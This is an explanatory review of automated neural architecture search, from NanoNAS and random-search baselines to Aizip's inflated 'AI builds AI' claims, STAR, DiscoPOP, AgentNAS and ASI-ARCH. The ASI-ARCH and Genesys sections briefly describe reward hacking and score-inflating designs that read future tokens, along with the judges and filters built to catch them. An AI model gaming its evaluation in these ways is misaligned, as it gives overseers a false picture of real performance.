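The new program saves a lot of working memory, the limit that ruled out designs in every infeasible case. Its best network scored 79.4% on the STM32H743, one of the two largest chips, compared with 76.8% for NanoNAS. NanoNAS had the better top score on the other seven chips. The new program did worst on large pictures, and Khan and colleagues blame the short proxy runs, which could not separate the best candidates there. They did not test whether longer runs would help.

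Khan and colleagues also didn't measure latency, but estimated it from the number of multiplications. By that estimate, the new networks would be slower on average, but the count is only a rough guide because speed also depends on the chip, as it did for Bartoli and colleagues' keyword spotters. They didn't compare their networks with MCUNet's either. Their results are good evidence that an ordinary computer can now run a search for networks that suit tiny chips, but they can't show whether the search finds more accurate networks than in 2020.

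### How much the search method adds

A program can also try designs at random. Early papers reported that this worked clearly worse than more sophisticated search methods. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, noted that some of these comparisons put little effort into random search. On a language task, one paper tried a single random design and another tried eight.

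They gave random search about as much computing as DARTS, a leading method that blends the options for each connection and adjusts the blend by gradient descent. They trained each random design for one pass, then repeatedly kept the best quarter and trained those designs four times as long. On the language task, they tested more than 300 designs this way. On CIFAR-10, the best random design had an error of 2.85%, compared with the 2.89% that Pham and colleagues had published.

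The table shows results on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| LSTM, a standard hand-designed network | 57.3 |
| The same LSTM with automatically tuned training settings | 56.3 |
| Pham and colleagues' design, as published | 56.3 |
| Pham and colleagues' method, as others reproduced it | 58.6 |
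| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 |
| Random search with shared weights, first run | 55.5 |
| Random search with shared weights, second run | 56.5 |

DARTS slightly outperformed random search with early stopping. Random search with shared weights beat DARTS in one run and lost to it in the other. Those two runs differed only in their random seeds, so a one-point difference between methods may be luck. Another hand-designed network, with a more elaborate output layer, scored 54.4 and beat everything in the table. Li and Talwalkar thought their own design would also improve with that output layer.

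A model's performance can depend heavily on how it is trained. Better training settings brought the tuned LSTM level with the published result of an architecture search, without any change to its architecture. The same effect appears in image networks. In figures that Cai and colleagues collected, training MobileNetV2 for eight times as long raised its ImageNet accuracy from 72.0% to 73.5%, above the 73.1% listed for a network that DARTS had found.

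The search space can matter more than the search method. Lin and colleagues ran the same search in several spaces, on a version of ImageNet with 100 categories. The space that their program had picked gave 78.7% accuracy, while others from its top ten averaged 74.7%. A huge space that included the best one gave only 77.0%, probably because it made the shared weights harder to train. In a separate test, using evolution instead of random search added only one point. Khan and colleagues' new search method saved time in NanoNAS's old space, but gained none of the accuracy that their full program had gained on the STM32H743.

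These results were difficult to check. Li and Talwalkar looked at 12 papers that introduced new methods at leading conferences since 2018, and none included everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

Parts of this criticism have good answers. Real and colleagues had already compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search using the same code and search space. They ran each method five times, with 20,000 networks per run. Evolution and reinforcement learning ended with similar accuracy, and both beat random search. Li and Talwalkar objected that this random search did not use early stopping, which makes random search much more efficient. But evolution could use similar shortcuts, so the experiment is still fair evidence that a search method can help when the number of candidates is large.

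Researchers also built standard benchmarks that list the accuracy of every design in a small space. Anyone can then compare search methods on equal terms by looking up results instead of training networks. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), whose *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* uses a language model to draw up the search space, point out that because these benchmarks cover image classification with one style of network, most later research stayed in that narrow setting.

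Newer benchmarks use more varied tasks. NAS-Bench-360, for example, includes sound tagging, heart recordings, satellite data and fluid flow. In results reprinted by Jeong and colleagues, a refined version of DARTS outperformed a standard image network on seven of the ten tasks, but outperformed designs by experts in each field on only three. Automatic search seems most useful when nobody has yet designed a good network for the task.

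### "AI building AI" in 2017

Google, where Zoph and Le worked, presented this line of research in 2017 under the name AutoML, and press reports described it as AI building AI. In 2019, Li and Talwalkar remarked on the "marketing resources" that industry had put behind it.

Even in Zoph and Le's original experiment, people did much of the design work. For the best network, Zoph and Le fixed the position of two layers that shrink the image. After the controller had trained its 12,800 candidates, they tried different values for the best one's learning rate and three other training settings. They then added 40 filters to every layer, which cut the error from 4.47% to 3.65%. The closest hand-designed rival had an error of 3.74%, and another, which saved parameters with a technique that Zoph and Le did not use, had 3.46%.

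Giving the controller more freedom did not help by itself. When it also had to choose how far each filter moves between positions, the error rose from 5.50% to 6.01%, because the larger search space was harder to search.

Aizip's announcement came in 2023, six years after those press reports. Programs that design neural networks already existed by then, so a claim to be first has to be based on something else, such as using general-purpose language models as the designers or automating the data and training as well.

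## The first pipelines announced as fully automated

Aizip based its claim to be first on automating every step for one kind of model. Yubei Chen, a co-founder of the company and a professor at UC Davis, told Fox News that "one type of model" could now go from data generation to deployment and testing without human intervention. Aizip developed the system, called Aizipline, with scientists from MIT, UC Berkeley, UC Davis and UC San Diego.

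### How the keyword-spotting pipeline worked

The fullest account comes from Shavit (2023), in *Artificial intelligence can now create AI on its own*, and consists mostly of company material and statements from the team. Its one example of full automation is keyword spotting. Pieced together from the techniques it lists, the process goes as follows:

1. Generative models synthesise the keyword in many voices, rooms and noise conditions. The program knows which word it asked for, so nobody has to listen to the clips and label them.
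2. An architecture search looks for a compact network.
3. The network trains with the chip's limits in mind. Lattice Semiconductor's *Aizip, Inc*, a partner's page, lists one common way of doing this among the company's tools. The program rounds the weights during training, so that the network learns to work with the less precise numbers it will have on the chip.
4. "Sim2real" testing checks whether a model that learned from simulated sound copes with real sound.
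5. Software converts the network into code for the chip, which can cost as little as $0.10.

In this description, large models mainly supply the training data. Chen similarly said that foundation models (large general-purpose models) and generative AI sped up data collection, preparation and testing, while architecture search and similar tools shortened the design stage. Architecture search doesn't need a large model, so "large models design small ones" only loosely summarizes what Aizip described.

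UC Davis' *New Model May Change Artificial Intelligence for Good* also emphasizes data. Chen compared the approach to helping someone cook spaghetti for the first time by giving them the one page they need instead of a whole cookbook.

### How the claim grew

The people behind the project described its independence in different ways.

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Chen, to Fox News | The pipeline can design a model "without human intervention in the process" |
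| Yan Sun, Aizip's chief executive, to Fox News | "the first step towards a bigger job of self-evolving AI" |
| Company material, in Shavit | Keyword spotting is fully automated, but some applications still need people |
| UC Davis | Models create and test new models "with minimal human intervention" |
| Chen, to UC Davis | "The goal is not to remove the human element" |

Most of these statements are compatible if only keyword spotting was fully automated, but readers could easily miss that limit. Sun and Chen showed Fox News a device that tracked human movement, and UC Davis wrote in a photo caption that other AI models had designed the model in a similar sensor. Neither explained whether people had helped.

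The press then changed the claim. In the remarks that Fox News quoted on 15 December, Sun and Chen spoke of building and designing small models. The word "replicate" came from the headline, and two days later Business Insider's *Large AI models can now create smaller AI tools without humans* (2023) attributed it to the team. On 18 December, CIOTech Outlook (2023) wrote that the scientists claimed to have "successfully replicated large AI models", including the one behind ChatGPT. Replicating a large model would have been a different and far more expensive achievement. On the same day, Hershman-Jones (2023) called the software a robot in *Researchers build an AI robot that can replicate and alter itself*.

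Tom's Guide's *AI breakthrough could let your next running shoes learn and adapt* described shoes with cushions that adjust to the wearer's movement. The Tech Tribune's *Researchers Develop Self-Replicating AI System for Customized IoT Devices* called the models in the shoes "AI clones". The number of articles also made the evidence look broader than it was. Tom's Guide quoted an email from Gert Cauwenberghs, a professor at UC San Diego, and one long sentence from the email appears word for word in Shavit's account.

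### What Aizip has published

Fox News called the announcement "research published Friday", but its article doesn't name a paper. Web searches didn't find a paper, code or benchmark for the pipeline, or a copy of Aizip's original release. A paper may exist, but without access to it, nobody outside the project can judge how well the pipeline worked.

The most basic missing figure is accuracy on real, continuous sound. Warden's baseline network did far worse on continuous audio than on short clips, and the gap could be even larger with synthetic clips. The false-alarm rate matters just as much. A device that makes one decision per second makes 86,400 a day, so a rate of 0.1% would wake it by mistake about 86 times.

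It is also unclear which step accounts for the performance. An ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a system at a time, could settle this. Aizip could train its own network and a standard one, each once on synthetic speech and once on real recordings, and compare the four results. If the standard network did as well as Aizip's when both were trained on synthetic speech, the architecture search would have added little.

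A pipeline may run without interruption during a demonstration because engineers spent months adjusting its settings for that task. Aizip said that its pipeline had become more than ten times as efficient over two years, and that it had developed and tested tens of thousands of models and delivered hundreds to customers. It didn't say how it measured efficiency or chose which models to deliver. In the same material, Chen listed questions the team was still working on, including how to define and ensure robustness in the real world and how to debug a model.

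Aizip's later announcements mostly concern small language models. In July 2024, it presented a series of them for devices with Arm-based chips. That December, it described a different pipeline, which repeatedly generates data, fine-tunes a model and evaluates it until the model reaches a target accuracy. The company reported that, in its own tests, the resulting system dealt satisfactorily with 97% of employees' questions, and its answers to a set of 22,000 questions matched those of a system using OpenAI's GPT-4o. In May 2025, Aizip opened a public site for comparing language models with fewer than 5 billion parameters. Outsiders can use the site to test finished models, but not the process that made them.

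Aizip appears to sell working products. Lattice Semiconductor mentions hundreds of models and millions of units sold. These figures make it more likely that Aizip's tools are useful, though a company could reach the same sales with engineers involved at every step.

### STAR: evolving the architecture of a language model

Two groups published their methods for automated design the following year, in enough detail to show where people were involved. Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, used evolution to design language models at the company Liquid AI. They began with a general formula that covers many kinds of layer:

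y_i = Σ_j T_ij(x) x_j

Here x_j is the representation of token j, y_i is the layer's output at position i, and T_ij(x) sets how strongly token j affects that output. The weights in T can depend on the input, as they do in attention. In a simple convolution, a token's influence on an output depends on the distance between their positions, and in a unit without memory, each token affects only its own output. Putting all of these into one family lets a program swap one for another.

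STAR writes each unit of a network as five digits. The first digit is the unit's type, and the other four specify which units it shares weights or intermediate results with, and how. In the four-unit design 21211–31112–21221–32112, the first and third units both start with 21, so they have the same type (2) and the same sharing group (1), and therefore share some weights.

The search works on a population of 16 designs, each with 24 units:

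1. The program trains each design on 1.3 billion tokens and measures its perplexity. It can also count the parameters or calculate how much memory the design needs for its cache.
2. It draws a few designs at random and keeps the best as a parent, then does the same for a second parent.
3. It cuts both parents' strings of digits at two random points and exchanges the pieces.
4. It changes some digits at random, with a probability of 10%, and repairs any string that no longer describes a valid network.
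5. The new designs form the next generation, along with the two best from the last. The search runs for 18 generations.

Thomas and colleagues then trained the eight most promising designs on 5 billion tokens each. The table compares the best design from each of three searches with two baselines. Transformer++ uses ordinary attention, and StripedMamba, which was designed by hand, mixes attention with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size summary from token to token. The score is the average over five tests, and the cache is for 4,096 tokens.

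| Model | Parameters | Cache | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | 85 million | 150 MB | 48.8 |
| StripedMamba | 80 million | 25 MB | 49.5 |
| STAR, searching for quality | 79 million | 100 MB | 51.0 |
| STAR, searching for quality and small size | 70 million | 114 MB | 50.4 |
| STAR, searching for quality and a small cache | 78 million | 22 MB | 50.2 |

Each search improved the qualities it measured. The design found by searching for quality alone needs four times as much cache as StripedMamba, because that search did not penalise large caches. About two-thirds of its lead over StripedMamba comes from SciQ, a test of school science questions.

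Thomas and colleagues then enlarged one of the small-cache designs to 1.1 billion parameters and trained it on 40 billion tokens. It matched StripedMamba's average score of 59.0 with 86 MB of cache instead of 136 MB. Transformer++ scored 57.4 and needed 805 MB. StripedMamba, a hybrid designed by hand, therefore already provided most of the saving over Transformer++, and the search reduced the cache by a further 37%.

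The search took roughly 250 to 300 short training runs. If computing is proportional to parameters times tokens, these runs together used about two-thirds as much computing as the final 1.1-billion-parameter run. Thomas and colleagues tried to save computing by evolving a block of eight units and stacking copies of it, but the results were worse than when they evolved the whole network.

STAR's search used no large model. It tested small networks to find a design for a bigger one, the reverse of what Aizip announced.

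### DiscoPOP: a language model that writes loss functions

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 propose new loss functions for post-training on pairs of better and worse answers. They did not change the architecture. The team worked at the Japanese company Sakana AI and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge.

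The standard loss for this, DPO, compares how the probabilities of the two answers have changed since training began:

ρ = ln(p_better / p_better at the start) − ln(p_worse / p_worse at the start)

If the better answer has become twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, ρ is 1.39. DPO's loss is ln(1 + e^(−x)), where x = βρ and developers choose β. The loss falls as x grows, so training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

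Lu and colleagues automated the search for a replacement:

1. GPT-4 receives several known losses as code, with their scores.
2. It writes a new loss in Python. A program runs basic tests on the code and returns any error message to GPT-4 for another attempt.
3. The program uses the loss to train a model with 7 billion parameters, keeping all the other settings fixed.
4. GPT-4 grades the trained model's answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, on a scale of up to 10.
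5. The program adds the new loss and its score to GPT-4's prompt, and the cycle repeats.

In a smaller trial on image classification, GPT-4 proposed a known variation on the standard loss, then tried a squared error, then combined the two. Lu and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was building on earlier results rather than guessing.

They tried about 100 losses for the language model. The best of them scored 7.978 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.888 for DPO. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, which the search had not used, the model trained with that loss won 10.7% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers, while DPO's won 11.2%. A pipeline that automatically kept the loss with the highest MT-Bench score would still have picked it.

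The loss that Lu and colleagues named DiscoPOP came only sixth on MT-Bench among the seven discoveries they listed. They chose it after further tests because its results were consistent and its shape was unusual. On AlpacaEval it won 13.2% of comparisons, ahead of DPO, with a standard error of about 1 point for each score. When the test corrected for the length of answers, DiscoPOP scored 14.8%, almost the same as the 14.7% scored by a DPO model that Hugging Face had released. On summaries of forum posts, DPO beat human-written references 88.3% of the time and DiscoPOP 87.6%. GPT-4 wrote the losses and also judged all of these tests, so any bias in GPT-4 could affect both.

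DiscoPOP blends two simpler losses:

(1 − s) × ln(1 + e^(−x)) + s × e^(−x), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/0.05))

| x | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| −0.1 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

DiscoPOP's loss is lower at −0.1 than at 0, so at the start of training it rewards the model for moving slightly towards the worse answer. Lu and colleagues suggested that this region might help by adding some randomness to training, but it can also trap a model. A model trained with β = 0.01 to write positive film reviews ended up writing mostly negative ones. At β = 2.5 and above, training broke down. The search had tested the loss only at β = 0.05.

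*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) instead searched for a loss on simulated physical-control tasks and then applied it to language models. It points out that DiscoPOP's search optimised the loss directly on the final task. A search on a separate task gives stronger evidence that a loss works generally, though Lu and colleagues did test DiscoPOP outside the search.

### Who made the decisions

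The five questions about automation can be put to all three systems.

| Who chose... | Aizipline for keyword spotting | STAR | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| the goal? | People | People | People |
| the data source? | Unclear; generative models made the speech | People, who used public web text | People, who used public sets of answers |
| the search space? | Unclear | People, who listed the types of unit and fixed the depth and width | People fixed the loss's inputs and output; GPT-4 wrote the code in between |
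| the evaluator? | Unclear | People | People |
| the final design? | Unclear | A rule picked eight finalists | People |

In the DiscoPOP project, GPT-4 had more freedom than any other designer here, because it could combine operations in ways nobody had listed. Yet the project also shows how much a person's judgement at the end can matter. Lu and colleagues wrote in their summary that they had worked "without (expert) human intervention", but the wording in their introduction, "without continual expert human intervention", is more accurate. People set up the experiment and interpreted its results, and the program did the repeated work in between.

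Thomas and colleagues also relied on existing human designs, including simple hybrids of known layers in the first population. They compared three evolutionary algorithms before choosing one for the main searches.

### Whether Aizip was first

The broadest form of the claim, that AI had designed AI for the first time, is false because earlier architecture searches, such as Zoph and Le's and MCUNet's, had already done so. Thomas and colleagues cite other successes from 2018 to 2021 in automatically designing networks for devices with limited resources. Language models had also been used as designers before. Lu and colleagues cite EvoPrompting, from the NeurIPS 2023 proceedings, in which language models wrote network architectures as code.

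Chen may be right about the narrower claim made to Fox News, of a "first proof of concept" covering one type of model from data generation to deployment. STAR and DiscoPOP came later, and each automated only part of that process, using data that people had chosen. But generating speech, searching for a small network and compiling it for a chip were all established techniques, so any novelty would be in connecting them without a person in between. Confirming this would require a record of one complete run, from the choice of keyword to the finished chip, listing every human action.

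## Language models that write new architectures

In the DiscoPOP project, GPT-4 wrote new loss functions but did not change the network. Other groups have used language models to write the network itself. Conventional NAS chooses from a list of options that people wrote, such as 8, 16, 24 or 32 filters per layer, while a language model can write the code for a layer that the list doesn't include.

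The approach dates from 2023, when EvoPrompting used language models to rewrite and combine the code of earlier networks in an evolutionary search. In *Can GPT-4 Perform Neural Architecture Search?*, from the same year, GPT-4 ran the search by picking options from a fixed list written by people, receiving the resulting network's score and picking again.

### Making sure the code works

Any choice of filter widths gives a network that runs, but code written by a language model may crash, train far too slowly or produce a misleadingly good score. Such a score can easily arise by accident when the new layers are for a language model. If a layer lets in information from later tokens, the network can read off the token it is supposed to predict. Its loss then drops below that of any valid design, and an automatic search ranks it first.

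*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a system that checks for such faults before using much computing power. A program confirms that the network starts up, processes data, uses only earlier tokens and can adjust all its weights. It then trains the network briefly on a small text to see whether the loss falls without excessive computation.

Genesys stores each design as a tree of units, such as attention and feed-forward parts, and works on one unit at a time:

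1. It picks an earlier design to modify, or two to combine, and looks up related work in a library of 297 papers.
2. One language model proposes a change. A second reviews the proposal and scores it, and the two continue until the score is high enough.
3. A planner chooses a unit that still needs code, and a coder writes it. If the unit fails a check, the coder tries again while the rest of the tree stays as it was.
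4. The system trains some of the finished designs and adds the results to its records.

Writing the code one unit at a time, with several attempts at each, raised the share of designs that worked by about 86 percentage points compared with asking for the code directly. A rough calculation shows how the gain could be so large. If a design has ten units and the coder gets each one right 80% of the time, a design written in one go works about 11% of the time. With up to five attempts at each unit, it works more than 99% of the time.

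The system produced 1,162 designs and fully tested 1,062 of them. It trained many versions with 14 million parameters and progressively fewer at larger sizes, up to 350 million. The best designs beat comparable networks, including ordinary transformers and the human-designed Mamba2, on six of nine standard tests. Some of that lead may be luck, because the best were picked from more than a thousand designs.

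People no longer supplied a list of parts, but they still required every block to accept and return data of the same shape, so that it would fit into a standard language model.

### AgentNAS: a language model draws up the list

A language model's proposals are close to independent guesses, even when it can see earlier results. It doesn't work through the combinations of its own ideas. Ordinary NAS is good at that, but needs a list to search. In AgentNAS, Jeong and colleagues have the language model write the list:

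1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 examines the data and proposes up to eight networks at a time, each with a training recipe (the learning rate, number of passes and similar settings). A program trains them for 30% of the proposed passes and returns the scores. After at most 160 trials, the eight best get full training, and the one that does best on validation data becomes the seed.
2. The model turns the seed into a scaffold with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. The scaffold keeps the seed's depth and general layout. Some slots swap out a whole stage of the network, while others sit between stages and can add a small extra step or do nothing.
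3. Real and colleagues' evolutionary method searches the combinations, again with at most 160 trials.

Twenty slots with eight options each allow 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, networks. An early version made each operation a separate slot and allowed up to 10⁹⁰ networks, which was far too many.

Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks. Seven came from a collection that hides what the data is about, so the model was given only the data's shape and had to learn the rest by running code on it. It identified the subject of only one of the seven, a set of chess positions. The table gives the percentage error on six of the 17 tasks, next to the best published result in the comparison.

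| Task | Best published | Seed | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical (pictures projected onto a sphere) | 48.23 | 45.08 | 38.71 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories) | 19.39 | 16.74 | 15.50 |
| GeoClassing | 3.97 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| NinaPro (hand movements) | 6.37 | 8.35 | 8.04 |
| CIFARTile (tiled photographs) | 7.72 | 11.20 | 8.48 |
| Chesseract (results of chess games) | 31.17 | 33.84 | 31.39 |

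AgentNAS gave the best result on 11 of the 17 tasks. The seed alone had beaten the published results on ten of them, so the search added only one more, a heart-recording task.

These figures come from a single run per task. Jeong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks ten times each. On Spherical, the average error fell from 47.42% to 45.21%, about a third of the improvement in the table, which came from one of the best of the ten runs. The search gave a statistically significant improvement on three of the six tasks, and the average error rose slightly on the other three.

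One experiment tested how much the training recipe contributed. It started with the first network that the language model had proposed for the Spherical task, which had an error of 77.32%, and let the model change only the recipe. After 160 trials, the error was 68.41%. When the model could change both the recipe and the network, it got the error down to 45.08%.

The training recipe still matters a lot when comparing AgentNAS with other methods. An earlier method called einspace had an error of 66.37% on Spherical, nearly 28 points worse than AgentNAS's final network. When Jeong and colleagues retrained the AgentNAS network with einspace's recipe, its error was 58.83%, which cut its lead to 7.5 points. This comparison may be a little unfair to AgentNAS, since a recipe that works well for one network can work badly for another. With the same recipe, AgentNAS beat einspace on four of the six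 tasks.

The language model's designs improved quickly at first, but then its new proposals stopped helping. On several combinations of task and language model, switching to neural architecture search (NAS) at that point worked better than asking for more proposals. The choice of search method mattered less. Random search did about as well as evolution, and each won on three of the six tasks. On CIFARTile, random search with these slots reached 11.28% error after 160 trials, compared with 69.10% after 1,000 trials in einspace's much wider space. Much of that gap probably comes from the seed network, because every random choice of slots is a variation on a network that already works.

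A search can only find improvements that the language model put in the slots. On a task about fluid flow, every alternative that Sonnet wrote for the most important layers kept the same central operation, so the search had nothing useful to choose from. Claude Opus 4.6 included a different operation, and the search picked it and improved the seed. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 designed better seeds than Sonnet on two tasks. But some of its slots contained defective parts, and the search made its networks worse on five of the six tasks. Writing a good set of alternatives seems to be harder than writing one good network.

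AgentNAS trained every candidate on one graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. The candidates are small networks for narrow tasks, much closer to those in Aizip's announcement than language models are.

### ASI-ARCH and its 1,773 experiments

A bigger experiment drew much more attention. Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, set language models to work on linear attention, the memory-saving kind of attention that Jet-Nemotron used. Their system, ASI-ARCH, starts from DeltaNet, a network that people designed, and repeats this loop:

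1. It picks one of the ten best designs so far as a parent, and four from the next forty as further examples.
2. A language model writes a rationale for a new design and then the code. A second model compares the rationale with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects repeats. Another check looks for layers that use later tokens or need too much computing.
3. A program trains a version with 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens. If the code crashes, the language model reads the error log and repairs it. The program discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that it is cheating.
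4. Another model analyses the result, compares it with the design's closest relatives, and looks for relevant ideas in notes on nearly 100 published papers.

The loop ranks designs by a fitness score:

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + judge]

The two Δ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in loss and in test scores. The function σ maps each to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning a tie with DeltaNet. The judge is a language model that gives marks out of 10 for qualities such as novelty, efficiency and complexity, which are then rescaled to the same range. Its instructions put DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, at 10.

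Liu, Nan and colleagues added the judge to prevent reward hacking, since a system scored only on numbers may raise them without making a better network. But a design that only ties with DeltaNet can gain as much from a perfect mark from the judge as from the largest possible fall in loss, so a search could drift towards designs that sound original. The judge had less influence on the final claims, which are based on measured results.

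The paper has changed since its first version.

| Stage | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Designs trained at 20 million parameters | 1,773 | 1,773 |
| Passed the first filter | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Trained at 340 million | About 400 | About 150 |
| Called state of the art | 106 | 105 |
| Size of the five finalists | 340 million | 1.3 billion |

The first filter was loose, since three-quarters of the designs passed it. Each test at this stage used only 500 questions, so a score of 37% has a standard error of about 2.2 points on one test and 0.8 points on the average of seven. Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet by only 0.37 points. The filter also required a lower loss, which is a steadier measure, but differences in test scores at this size mean very little.

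PathGateFusionNet, the best of the five, averaged 48.51% on eight tests in the first version's final comparison. DeltaNet averaged 46.54%, Gated DeltaNet 47.32% and Mamba2 47.84%. More than half of the lead over DeltaNet came from one test of yes-or-no questions, on which DeltaNet did unusually badly. The average lead is 1.97 points on all eight tests and 1.07 on the other seven.

The later version's test at 1.3 billion parameters is a better guide. The best of the five designs beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while Mamba2 beat DeltaNet by 0.34. Some of the 0.97 is probably luck, because it is the highest of five results. On new benchmarks, the five designs gained an average of only 0.29 points. That average doesn't depend on picking the best design, and it suggests a real but small improvement.

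### The claims made for ASI-ARCH

In the first version of their paper, Liu, Nan and colleagues called the system "the first demonstration of Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". The title refers to AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, partly with a move that experts had not expected. They compared their designs with that move, but their results don't support the comparison, because the designs only narrowly beat other small networks on standard tests.

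They also claimed the first "scaling law" for scientific discovery, because the number of state-of-the-art designs rose in a nearly straight line with the computing they used. Repeated guessing would also produce a straight line. If each attempt has a 6% chance of passing a fixed bar, 100 attempts produce about six successes and 1,000 about 60, even if the system learns nothing. To show that discovery itself improves with more computing, they would need evidence that the designs got steadily better or that later attempts succeeded more often.

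Web searches found no independent replication of ASI-ARCH and little careful criticism of it. *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it a "very fast, very expensive grad-student simulator" but accepted that the engineering was real. The forum marked the post as below its standard for writing on AI, so the post carries little weight. Liu, Nan and colleagues released the system and the designs, so outside researchers can test them.

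*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), published by a group that overlaps with the one behind ASI-ARCH, almost certainly describes the same architecture search. It reports 1,773 rounds, 105 designs that beat DeltaNet, and a best gain of 0.97 points, all of which closely match ASI-ARCH's figures. The earlier paper describes 1,350 designs as having passed a filter, whereas *ASI-Evolve* gives 1,350 as the number of candidates the system generated. The two papers should be counted as one successful architecture search.

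*ASI-Evolve* also used the same kind of loop to write rules for cleaning training text, which raised average test scores by 3.96 points. The loop wrote new reinforcement learning algorithms too, and these beat GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, by up to 12.5 points on one set of competition problems. Xu and colleagues found that notes from human papers helped the system improve faster at the start. Later, its own records became the main source of ideas, and the rule for choosing which old designs to build on made a large difference.

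### One agent, ten weeks

Papers about such systems mostly report the winning designs, but *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes the course of the search. Safdar and Saadeldin, at University College Dublin, gave a single agent an unusual kind of image network to improve and let it run about 100 experiments, one after another. The work took about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours.

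Most image transformers compare different parts of a picture, but Safdar and Saadeldin restricted theirs to comparing channels, the maps in which the network records different features. They chose this restriction partly because standard recipes would not fit it. After each experiment, the agent kept the change if accuracy had improved and otherwise undid it.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 26.92 points, from 69.67% to 96.59%. The agent's first change, adding a feed-forward network to each block, produced 21.41 of those points. Almost every transformer already has this component, so the agent's largest gain came from fixing a weak baseline.

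The table shows how the first 42 experiments went.

| Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 points |

During the long plateau, the agent kept producing plausible ideas but did not recognise that it had used up the useful ones. Safdar and Saadeldin then gave it access to scientific papers, told it to cite them, and allowed it to change the code. The share of its experiments that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%. They describe this as breaking through the plateau, and the agent did go on to improve the network. But the share of successful experiments rose only from 36% to 38%, and the average gain per success was smaller than in the first phase, even when the agent's first idea is excluded. Safdar and Saadeldin made all three changes at once, so it is impossible to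 tell which one helped.

The rules caused part of the plateau. An agent that must keep or undo each change can't develop two designs in parallel, or combine two changes that fail separately but might work together. The agent was also cautious. After a bold idea failed, it went back to small changes for several experiments, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. Late in the project it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on the same design.

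People intervened more often than the word "autonomous" suggests. Safdar and Saadeldin logged nine interventions, including the original brief and the decision to stop. The agent chose the individual experiments and wrote the code, but people decided when the whole approach had to change. For example, they told the agent to retune its settings when it moved to larger networks, and to try structural changes when it stalled. Once, they gave it a list of five possible directions, and it adapted all five.

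This was a single run of one agent on one problem, and no human researcher tried the same problem with the same computing power for comparison. Still, the agent's written record is unusually good evidence of how such a project can stall.

### Sixteen agents with different training

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026), Liu, An and colleagues tried to keep a search from settling on one line of thought by giving each of 16 agents a written background in a different field. One agent reasoned like a specialist in filtering noisy signals, and another like a designer of algorithms for data streams. All 16 ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each kept private notes, and all could read a shared record of proposals and results.

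The team had a budget of 80 research rounds. A rule decided which agent should make the next proposal, using the score

average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of rounds the agent has had, N is the total for the whole team, and recent rounds count for more than old ones. The reward is the improvement over the best design known when the round began, or zero if there was no improvement.

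Suppose that c is 0.1 and the team has had 40 rounds. Agent A has had four, with an average reward of 0.10, and agent B has had one, with no reward. Leaving out the extra weight on recent rounds, A scores 0.196 and B 0.192, so A goes next. If A fails, its average drops to 0.08 and its score to 0.166. B then has the higher score and gets the next turn, even though it has earned no reward. The Dublin agent had no rule for moving on from a line of work that had stopped producing results.

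Before any training, two reviewers checked each proposal, and a separate agent wrote the code. Each training step also had to take less than 1.2 times as long as it did for Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), the human-designed starting point. When Liu, An and colleagues removed the written backgrounds, the search stalled early. Removing the private notes also led to weaker designs, although the agents could still read the shared results.

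### New ideas or new combinations

Much of what these systems produce recombines existing ideas. Liu, Nan and colleagues traced the ideas in ASI-ARCH's best designs and classed only 6.6% as original, with the rest coming from published papers or the system's earlier experiments. The five finalists all run several known operations side by side, such as DeltaNet's memory and a direct copy of the input, and learn how to mix the results. They differ mainly in the gates that do the mixing.

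Safdar and Saadeldin came to a similar view of their agent, which selected and adapted ideas from the literature. It could still depart from standard practice when its results supported the change. Image transformers usually work better with several attention heads, but the agent twice found that one head was better for comparing channels, and kept one. Safdar and Saadeldin list this among several known findings that the agent reached through its own experiments.

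A language model can also fit a known idea to a new task without being told what the task needs. For the chess positions, Sonnet designed a network with a separate branch for each type of piece. The search then removed the gate from each branch and put a single gate where the branches met. Both steps used existing operations, but a conventional list of layers would not have included the branches.

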